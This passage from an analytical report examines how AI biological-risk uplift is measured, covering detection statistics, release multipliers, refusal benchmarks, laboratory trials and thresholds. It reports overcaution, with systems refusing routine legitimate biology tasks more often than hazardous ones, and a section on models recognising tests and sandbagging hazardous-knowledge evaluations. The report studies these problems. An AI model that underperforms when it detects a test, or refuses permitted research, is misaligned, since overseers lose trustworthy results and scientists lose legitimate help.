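Doubling the number of attackers adds ten flags, while making the detector slightly more sensitive adds 20,000. Similarly, a change in a model's behaviour can change the number of refusals even if users ask the same questions. OpenAI's executives, for example, reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

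To separate these explanations, a company would need to publish its numbers of active users and biology conversations alongside its detections. It could also run the same version of its detector on samples from different months to remove the effect of improvements to the detector. If it reports confirmed cases, it would need to include the hours investigators worked, since a team twice the size will probably find more.

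To estimate the false-alarm rate, an outside auditor could take a random sample of flagged conversations and have specialists judge them without seeing the company's verdict. Missed cases are harder to estimate, because a random sample of 10,000 users from the invented population would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of the ten attackers. The auditor could instead have specialists pose as attackers, without telling the company's reviewers, and count how many the reviewers catch. But the result would depend on how closely the specialists behaved like real attackers.

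A legal duty to report could make companies' figures more comparable. A Turkish article in DonanımHaber about a *Wall Street Journal* investigation describes a bill, introduced in the US House in June 2026, that would require developers of advanced models to report biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The totals would still depend on what counts as an incident, and if every flag counted, most of the reports would be false alarms.

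### Why companies publish so little

The National (2026) quotes a social media user complaining that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". This is a fair objection, particularly because the disclosure supports policies that Anthropic favours, such as restricting advanced biological abilities to trusted users. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought the company was trying to act responsibly, provided its account was accurate.

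There are good reasons to withhold some of the evidence. Anthropic left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries because it could not show that they meant harm, and identifying them could harm them. In the North Carolina case, for example, news outlets named the woman when police arrested her, months before prosecutors dropped the charges. Publishing the conversations could also spread dangerous research, and a precise account of what triggered an investigation would help other people avoid one. Anthropic did share findings with government authorities and other AI companies, which could check parts of its account privately.

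Protecting ordinary users' privacy limits what even an auditor can check. Some business customers use services that don't retain their conversations, often for good reasons such as protecting medical records or unpublished research. Users in the mosquito-borne virus case reached Claude through such a service. Anthropic now argues that it needs to retain at least some data to identify misuse, but that would mean storing the confidential work of many harmless scientists to find a few suspicious ones.

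## How widely the capability is available

A developer can scan conversations and ban accounts only while its model runs on its own servers, but people can run an open-weight model anywhere. The danger from a capability therefore depends partly on its distribution, meaning both how many people can use it and under what conditions, and how uplift varies with skill. Access can range from anyone with the hardware to a few vetted scientists. Variation with skill matters because a model that helps only beginners and one that helps only experts may have the same average effect in a trial.

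### Counting newly capable people

Suppose a model improves the chance of completing a difficult laboratory task for two groups. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.2% | 11% |
| Newly capable people | 1,000 | 100 |

The experts gain ten times as many percentage points, but the novices account for ten times as many newly capable people because there are a hundred times as many of them. This assumes that everyone in both groups can use the model. If the developer offers it only to vetted professionals, the 1,000 newly capable novices are no longer counted and the 100 experts remain.

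The count also leaves out intent. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, a biologist is ten times as likely as a science graduate to attempt an attack in a given year. If the same ratio held between these experts and novices, the two groups would add equal numbers of attempts.

The group with more capable people may have fewer who can act, because they also need a laboratory and materials. If 2% of 1,000 capable novices and half of 100 capable experts could obtain these, 20 novices and 50 experts would be in a position to act. An expert who can alter a pathogen might also kill far more people than a novice who can only copy a known one. A count of capable people is a useful input to a risk model, but it doesn't show which group is more dangerous.

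### A multiplier for each kind of release

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues represent the conditions of access with a single number, which they call an exposure scalar:

> added harm under a given kind of release = release multiplier × added harm with public access

Public access through the developer's servers has a multiplier of 1. The table applies the multipliers to an estimate of how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to the yearly damage from cyber attacks.

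| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights get a higher value because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. The value for vetted customers is a range because few unskilled criminals would pass an identity check, but a state could pose as a legitimate customer.

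Each multiplier is in principle the product of four factors, plus a term for leaks and theft. The factors are the attacker's chance of getting access, the share of the model's ability that remains, how fast the attacker can use it, and the chance of escaping detection. For vetted customers, Anterola and colleagues set the chance of access at 0.01 for the least skilled attackers and close to 1 for states. Leaving leaks aside, the other three factors must therefore multiply to about 0.1 for both groups, so nearly all the variation in the multiplier comes from an assumption about how well vetting works.

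All the values are assumptions, which Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors." They give them only for cyber attacks, so there is no biological version to apply. Their calculation is more useful as a target for auditors. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. An auditor could test whether a company's vetting and monitoring achieve that, although the target depends on the very rough estimate of $67.9 billion.

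A constant value for open weights is also hard to defend, because the effect of removing safeguards depends on how well they worked. Removing safeguards that block 90% of the harm multiplies the remaining harm by ten, while removing ones that block 20% multiplies it by only 1.25. A yearly multiplier also doesn't account for the fact that a company can fix a model on its own servers next month but can't change weights it has already released.

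### Beam and marginal risk

Developers of open-weight models usually ask only how much a release adds to what people can already download. Reflection, an American company, does this in its *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026. It rates the biological risk of Beam, its first open-weight model, as "Limited", meaning that the model neither materially favours attackers over defenders nor materially widens the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

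Part of the evidence comes from a small trial in which an outside firm recruited people with at most an undergraduate education, none of it scientific or technical. Ten of them used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with no help except from their assigned model, whose name Reflection hid from them. Nobody did any laboratory work. A specialist then marked each plan on 14 weighted pass-or-fail items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence.

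| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The gap between the means comes mostly from one participant in the Kimi K3 group, who scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the two models were equally helpful, a split at least this favourable to Beam would occur by chance half the time.

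Reflection acknowledges that the sample is small, the difference is not statistically significant, the trial covers only one pathogen, and nobody checked whether the plans would work. It treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which is more than the trial can establish. One of the ten scores with Beam was above zero, so the 95% interval for the share of similar novices who would make some progress with it runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Most scores were zero, which suggests that neither model takes a typical novice far in five hours, but attackers can spend longer and may not be typical.

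The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift over using the internet alone. Reflection chose this design deliberately because it wanted to compare Beam with another open model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* defines marginal risk differently, as what an open model adds to published genetic sequences and search tools, and treats how much that is as an open question. Beam could therefore add almost no risk beyond the other open model but still add a good deal beyond those sequences and tools.

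### When every release passes

In the invented series of five releases near the beginning, the total risk rose unnoticed because developers compared each model only with the last. Each step in that series was small, but Beam's trial shows that large steps can go unnoticed too. If 10% of novices made some progress with one model and 40% did with the next, a trial with ten people in each group would find a significant difference only about 29% of the time. Several developers in a row could run such a trial, find no significant difference, and call their models comparable to what was already available.

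A model that is no better at biology than its rivals can still add risk by reaching more people. Reflection claims that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class, which would make it cheaper to run. At 501 billion parameters, though, it is still far too large for an ordinary laptop. A new model may also have different safeguards from older ones. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) worry that people could exploit these differences by asking several models, so they want developers to agree on a minimum standard of refusal.

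If the two models are interchangeable, Reflection has a good reason to release Beam, since nobody can recall Kimi K3. But that doesn't show the existing level of risk is acceptable. If every open model were dangerous, an equally dangerous new one would still get a "Limited" rating.

Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with a fixed reference score of 31% for human experts. Beam scored highest, but four others were within a point of it, so it adds very little knowledge of this kind relative to the other models. A rating based only on that comparison leaves out how far all 13 models scored above the experts.

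### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer or an approved company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

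The evidence specific to biology is less complete. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. This small gap may have changed, because developers of both open and closed models have released several generations since.

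In the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, closed models released in about spring 2025 scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test when working alone. Reflection's report gives Kimi K3 a score of 59.3% on what appears to be the same test, and seven of the 13 open models scored above 49.2%. Open models had therefore caught up with those closed models within roughly 18 months, and possibly much sooner. This is only a rough upper limit on the lag, because the two teams may have used different settings.

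The Virology Capabilities Test scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are not directly comparable. GLM-5.2, the best open model in Reflection's tests, scored 56.4% on the questions without images. GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on the full set, after SecureBio excluded the questions it refused. The difference of less than two points may therefore partly reflect the different questions and treatment of refusals. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months open models lag in biology that avoids these problems.

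The lag limits how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability from becoming widely available. If open models trail by less than a year, ones as knowledgeable as the models that led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to strengthen their precautions in 2025 would have been available for download some time in 2026. The delay helps if governments and DNA suppliers use it to prepare.

### Why the refusal rate ranks models badly

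What people can get from a closed model depends on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. The simplest measure of safeguards is the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. In the next invented example, three models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Overall refusal rate | Gap between the two |
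|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 90% | 10 points |
| B | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 75 points |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0 points |

B usually refuses harmful requests and answers legitimate ones, whereas C refuses at random. A refuses nearly everything, so a scientist would find it almost useless. Refusal rate doesn't capture these differences, and by that measure A looks far safer than the others and B looks barely better than C.

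Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found a similar problem in real models. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, with the same task in each set but a protein from a harmless, a borderline or a more dangerous source. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best, with only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than its predecessors and was no better at catching the risky prompts, so it presumably refused more harmless ones.

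Their measure of separation, Youden's J, is essentially the gap in the last column of the table, and it has two problems. One of the "dual-use" prompts asks for a protein that binds to a toxin, which is how some antidotes work, so a refusal there isn't clearly correct. J also gives equal weight to both kinds of error. Suppose real users send model A or B one harmful request for every 1,000 legitimate ones. For every 1,000 legitimate requests, A would wrongly refuse 800 more than B and stop an extra 0.15 harmful ones. The developer should prefer A only if one harmful answer is worse than about 5,300 wrongful refusals. That might be true of help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, though it would be absurd for spam.

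Models did much worse on another paired test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). It gave 16 combinations of model and agent software 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

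The two rates were also strongly correlated across systems (0.91), which suggests that a general level of caution explains most of the differences between systems. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The study's design partly explains the result, since the team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs, while many of the routine ones mentioned pathogens or toxins. The result still shows that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a system recognises danger.

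### Different answers for different users

Marshall and colleagues sort biology into three sets: a narrow set that could contribute to a catastrophe (249 prompts in the benchmark), legitimate research with serious potential for misuse (149), and the rest of biology (144). They propose that everyone should get answers about the third set, that verified researchers should also get answers about the second, and that general users should not get answers about the first. A single pass mark for refusals would assume that every user should get the same answers. For models that work as agents, *ABC-Bench* similarly suggests tiered access to DNA-fragment design and laboratory robots, but would restrict, for all users, help with getting past DNA suppliers' checks.

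Reflection tested its open model Beam with the *BioTIER* prompts. Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and answered 97.2% of the 144 that it should answer. Only one of the other 12 open models refused more of the prompts it should refuse, and ten refused 35.9% or less. Beam's safeguards are therefore good for an open model. However, the score applies only to the model as Reflection released it, and users can alter an open model, so Beam's refusals are a weaker protection than the same refusals by a closed model.

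### Safeguard-conditioned uplift

Even a good pair of refusal rates doesn't show which safeguard did the work. A company that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model may add its own filter and then take credit for requests that the original developer had already blocked. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the two. The method compares a model with and without a given set of safeguards on four measures:

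- accuracy on ordinary biology questions;
- the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block or change;
- the gap between their interventions on risky and on harmless requests; and
- the number of correct answers to questions about hazardous knowledge that still reach the user.

"Uplift" here means the change in these benchmark results. It doesn't directly measure what a person could achieve, so it isn't comparable with the uplift in the trials of novices. Mahato keeps the four measures separate because a safeguard can improve one while worsening another.

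The method also sets a limit in advance that safeguards may interfere with no more than 20% of legitimate requests. In one of the studies, two of six combinations of model and added filter met this limit while still intervening more often on risky requests than on legitimate ones. Both used the same Claude Opus model, whose own refusals produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the two rates. One added filter reduced the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, so neither helped.

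Both combinations then failed on 104 new pairs of prompts. They still intervened more often on the risky prompts, but the upper confidence limits for interference with harmless ones were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the permitted 20%. On another set of legitimate questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% before any added filter screened them. An added filter can only block more requests, so no filter setting could have met the limit.

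None of these counts measures how much useful information remains in an answer. Weidener and colleagues checked 18 frontier models for answers that hedged on dual-use prompts but helped anyway, and found that half of the models sometimes gave them. A simple count of refusals records such answers as full compliance. Mahato tried using language models to judge the content of the answers, but none passed the reliability tests set in advance. To find out how much a safeguard reduces what people can do, researchers would need to give some volunteers a model with the safeguard and others the same model without it. The published trials do not seem to have made that comparison.

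## Where the measurements disagree and what that says about validity

Researchers tested models of roughly the same generation in 2025 and got very different results depending on what they measured.

| Kind of evidence | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: virologists, then o3 alone | 22.1% | 43.8% | 2.0 |
| The same test: novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
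| Active Site's laboratory trial: cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Active Site's laboratory trial: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Findings from the UK AI Security Institute seem to conflict with the last two rows. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with a model as with the internet alone. But writing a protocol is closer to what the desk trials measured. The institute also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but this shows uplift only if they do better than novices without one. More than half of Active Site's internet group also succeeded at cell culture.

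Anterola and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the biological evidence. Models help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but their help with a whole attack pathway is "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", meaning it has not risen steadily from one model to the next. In cyber attacks, by contrast, the chance of success rises fairly predictably with a model's capability.

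### Testing the explanations

Small samples explain why the laboratory trial had little chance of a significant result, but they are a poor explanation for the gap between the desk and the laboratory. In the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models gave about three and a half times as many right answers. The laboratory estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times as many successes, with an upper limit of 2.62. After allowing for the uncertainty in both ratios, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. (This is a rough calculation, because the two teams used different tasks and statistical methods.)

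The age of the models doesn't explain the gap either, because participants in both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Newer models might close the gap, but that is a separate matter from why it existed in 2025.

Wrong advice is a more plausible explanation. Although o3 beat the experts on the virology test, it scored only 43.8%. A novice who needed three right answers in a row would get them about 8% of the time if the errors were independent. The test's all-or-nothing marking exaggerates the problem, since a partly right answer may be good enough in the lab. Still, about half of the people in Active Site's model group who requested cloning materials later failed because they chose the wrong DNA or method.

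Some of those mistakes may have come from poor use of the models. In the desk trial, participants could paste questions written by experts in technical language straight into a chatbot. In the laboratory, a novice had to notice that something was wrong, work out what was relevant and describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference is why written tests overestimate how useful models are to beginners.

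Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) over the eight weeks. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But people who run into trouble ask more questions, so heavy use may partly reflect difficulty. A trial that gave randomly chosen participants extra training would be more informative.

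In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares learning the hands-on skills of laboratory biology to learning plumbing or surgery. She reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn even how to move small volumes of liquid. The Active Site trial partly supports her. So few participants passed the pipetting task at first that the organisers relaxed, on the second day, the requirement for moving on to other tasks. By the end, though, about 80% had met the full standard without a teacher.

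Olvera's main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera blames the specialists' lack of experience with the particular steps. Some of the mistakes she describes seem to come from gaps in knowledge that a competent adviser could have pointed out, so the case is better evidence for the value of expertise in general than for the value of manual skill. It also doesn't show whether a good chatbot would have helped.

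A larger trial could separate these explanations by comparing an internet-only group with several others.

| If novices do much better with... | ...the main problem in 2025 was probably |
|---|---|
| the same 2025 models, in a much larger trial | too few participants |
| a 2026 model | errors in the older models' advice |
| the same 2025 models and a trained person to question them | poor use of the models |
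| a correct protocol written by an expert | wrong advice or poor use, but not manual skill |
| none of these | hands-on skill |

Such a trial, with 250 people in each of five groups, would cost about $15 million at Active Site's average cost per participant. The real figure would be lower because many of the costs are fixed. A cheaper version could use only the cloning task. The developers would also have to keep the 2025 models available.

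### Does the test measure the right thing?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles. According to the paper, a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

In biology, the measurements disagree partly because "uplift" covers at least two constructs. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which an AI system raises a beginner's practical skill until they can competently perform a complex technical task. The desk trials measured knowledge-based uplift and Active Site measured something much closer to real uplift, so the results can both be right. It would be a mistake to treat the fivefold gain on virology questions as the gain in making a virus, or the laboratory result as evidence that models don't help people plan.

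Most tests of models also cover only part of the construct. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) groups its chemical and biological tests under knowledge and experimental design, and acknowledges that they don't cover every capability that could matter in real use. Neither group measures whether anyone can carry out an experiment. Some benchmarks may not measure what their titles suggest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistical features, such as sequence length. The review recommends checking that scores hold up after controlling for these shortcuts.

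A test with gaps in coverage can still predict the outcome, as a written exam might predict who will become a good surgeon, but the early evidence on whether these tests do so is discouraging. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on a benchmark of cloning scenarios, yet cloning was the only one of the five laboratory tasks in which the model group did worse than the internet group. The difference was tiny, but if the benchmark were a useful predictor, the model group should have done better. Refusal tests have a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, which found that a model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the protein sequences it generated.

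One disappointing task isn't enough to dismiss benchmarks. In a post for METR, Righetti sensibly proposes checking them against regular laboratory trials, but this will take a long time if each trial yields one overall result. Two trials a year for three years would produce six pairs of benchmark scores and uplift estimates, and the correlation between them would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing benchmark questions with individual laboratory steps would give researchers more data from each trial.

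Developers can't just replace benchmarks with trials, because uplift studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, as Marshall and colleagues point out. Benchmarks will remain the only evidence available for most new models at release, so it matters how well they predict uplift.

### Epoch AI's critique

In June 2025, before the Active Site trial began, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined eight AI companies' biological-risk testing. Anthropic had just strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg wanted to know whether the tests supported that decision.

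Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the questions were little like the problems an attacker would face. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, asks models to find errors that the question writers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test because its questions are difficult and concern practical knowledge.

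Epoch AI could say much less about the companies' private tests. In Anthropic's trial of acquisition plans, the threshold for significant added risk was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. Anthropic's report didn't explain the scale, but if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. For four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), Epoch AI found no published information on whether they had run biological tests at all.

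Ho and Berg also thought the tests failed to answer the sceptics' two main objections, that attackers need physical skill and a laboratory. They gave both objections some weight but doubted either was decisive. Virologists did not seem to rate manual skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

Despite these criticisms, they concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking precautions. This is consistent, because Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and weak tests make that harder to rule out. The argument awkwardly implies that a company with worse tests has more reason for caution. In practice, a company with no tests at all may feel no pressure to act, as Epoch AI's list of silent companies suggests.

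Active Site's result has since strengthened the first objection. But it appeared about nine months after Anthropic had to decide, and its confidence interval included a gain of nearly seven percentage points.

### Why laboratory trials can be wrong in either direction

A laboratory trial is closer to the real task than a quiz, but it can still overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, worked on separate tasks and got a simplified version of cloning. These conditions probably made success more common than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

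A trial that supplies a laboratory and materials can overstate the absolute gain from a model and still measure the ratio correctly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model doubles success at the bench from 10% to 20%, and that one attacker in ten can obtain a laboratory and materials. The overall success rates are then 1% without the model and 2% with it. The trial would show a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 1, but the ratio would be the same. If the model also raised the share of attackers who could obtain a laboratory and materials from 10% to 15%, the overall rate with the model would be 3%, and the trial would understate the ratio as 2 instead of 3.

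Simplifying a task can also increase or decrease the measured uplift. This may increase uplift by removing a physical obstacle that no chatbot could help with, or decrease it by removing the planning where a chatbot would have helped most.

Other features of a trial are more likely to hide uplift. Ho and Berg mention that real attackers may have much more time, motivation and persistence, whereas Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. The trial also lasted only eight weeks. With another eight, more of the people who had got further with a model's help might have finished, or the internet group might have caught up.

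Participants' inexperience with models also affects the results. Righetti argues that a trial measures the model's ability together with people's ability to use it, and that many people are slow to learn. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect overall. The trial probably overstates the absolute chance that a novice completes a virus, because the effect of providing a free laboratory probably outweighs the others, but it could easily understate the ratio between the groups.

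### Novices or experts

Companies mostly measure help to novices, largely because there are so many of them. Righetti's bioterrorism model shows how much the size of a group matters. In the model, an imagined AI system enables two million more science graduates to make a virus. At his assumed rate for graduates, 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would add 0.06 attempts a year, even without the increase in motive that he also assumes. His rate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology is ten times as high, at 0.3 per million, but there are only 150,000 of them, so together they would make at most 0.045 attempts a year.

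The opposing argument is partly that experts should benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If developers wait for a trial to show that novices succeed, skilled people may already have had the same help for a year or more. Some past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo had microbiologists, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher. An expert may also be able to do far more harm per attempt.

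But an expert's advantage also limits uplift, since a virologist who can already make a virus gains little from being told how. The people with the most to gain may be in between, such as someone with a biology degree who has worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. Active Site's trial provides little evidence about this group, since 84% of its participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

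Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from each other. One solution is a crossover design, in which each person does two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial with ten experts is about as precise as a trial that splits 100 experts into two groups. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design, without the random order, for their ten participants from outside science. The design works only if the tasks are equally difficult and people don't carry over what they learned from the first to the second.

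Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though he expects these to be substantially harder than trials with novices. A trial of novel research has no established protocol to mark people against, and work with both peaceful and harmful uses needs closer oversight. Given his figures for science graduates, it might be better to start with people who have some relevant training than with leading virologists.

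### When a model recognises a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning to the AI industry. Software in the cars detected when they were being tested and reduced emissions only then. A language model could similarly distort test results if it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if nobody designed it to.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *AI Sandbagging* (Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do worse on questions about hazardous knowledge when told to, while doing about as well as usual on other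 questions. Neither paper shows that a model has, unprompted, recognised a biological test and underperformed on it, and both predate the models of 2026.

For a rule-out test, even occasional underperformance would matter. In the earlier invented example, a model that failed a sound test had a 2% chance of being dangerous. If one in five of the dangerous models that would have passed recognised the test and failed it instead, that chance would rise to 9%. Recognising a refusal test would also make a model look safer than it is, because it would refuse more in the test than in ordinary use.

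Deliberate underperformance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between written-test and laboratory results, since the models did very well on the written tests, where they should most easily recognize that they are being tested. Researchers could check by giving a model the same cloning problem as an exam question and as a confused message from a beginner. A large difference in performance would not be enough to show deliberate underperformance, because a vague message is harder to answer well.

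### Secrecy and replication

STREAM has 28 criteria for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks, including how evaluators got the best performance from a model, how human experts performed and what result would rule out a danger. The criteria assess the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could meet the standard by perfectly describing a bad test.

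*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three safety reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies behind all three models had helped write the standard, which came out after the reports. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn the company's conclusions.

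These omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio used the harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and measured an improvement from 35% for o1 to 44% for o3 that the easier format had not shown. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

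Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a list of questions about weapons could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. STREAM proposes giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement about it. This is better than asking readers to trust the company, but it isn't replication, because nobody else can find a flaw that the independent body misses. Even a very detailed report may not be enough to repeat a test, because the company may have used a private version of the model.

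Researchers can publish more about a test when its task is harmless. Hong and colleagues could publish their success criteria and much of their method because their virus cannot reproduce by itself. Another laboratory could repeat the trial and might find a mistake. But a harmless task is also less like making a weapon, so the result is a less valid measure of weapon risk. A private test on a dangerous pathogen is more valid but harder for outsiders to check. It seems reasonable to use both kinds of test and check whether they rank models in the same order.

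### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, model credits and access to models. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

The government's own text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces, has a different emphasis. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, so it is mainly meant to test whether AI can help defenders. The text mentions understanding and preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, but announces no trials of uplift.

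The AI Security Institute remains responsible for evaluating models and received £120 million in extra funding in the same announcement, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (The article gives the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion and the government's text are both consistent with pounds.) Keeping the lab separate from the institute has an advantage, because a lab that depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of its support would be poorly placed to judge whether their models are too dangerous to release.

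Developers may run some of the missing trials. Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that it was in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

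## Choosing thresholds and acting on them

Developers must decide what to do with a finished model before better trials are available. Most have promised to add safeguards to a model, or withhold it, once it reaches a stated threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that all the frontier AI companies agreed in the Seoul commitments of 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks. They also cite a METR count of twelve company safety policies, which found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting development.

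### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than a set amount of computing power | Easy to check, even before training starts | A poor guide to what a model can do in biology |
| Capability | The model finds faults in virology experiments as well as a specialist does | Testers can measure it fairly directly | Doesn't show how much harm would follow |
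| Outcome | Novices with the model can complete a defined attack scenario | Closer to real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | The model would add more than ten expected deaths a year | Measures what people care about | The estimate is very uncertain |

Compute thresholds also go out of date. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained two years from now could match one trained today using nine times its computing power. A fixed limit would then let through increasingly capable models.

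Most biological thresholds concern capabilities or outcomes. The Forum considers capability thresholds a reasonable compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and indicate danger better than computing power does.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) recommends thinking about misuse in terms of expected harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of expected harm to help set a capability threshold, not to decide whether to release a particular model. Someone first decides how much added harm is tolerable and works out what capability would cause it. The developer then only has to test for that capability. The most uncertain calculation is therefore done before anyone has a finished model to sell, but an error in it would affect every later decision. In biology, the calculation also has to be made without a test that covers the whole attack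 pathway.

A model can cross one kind of threshold and not another. Suppose a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work, but only vetted scientists can use it. The model has crossed a capability threshold, but novices are no closer to completing an attack.

### The companies' wording

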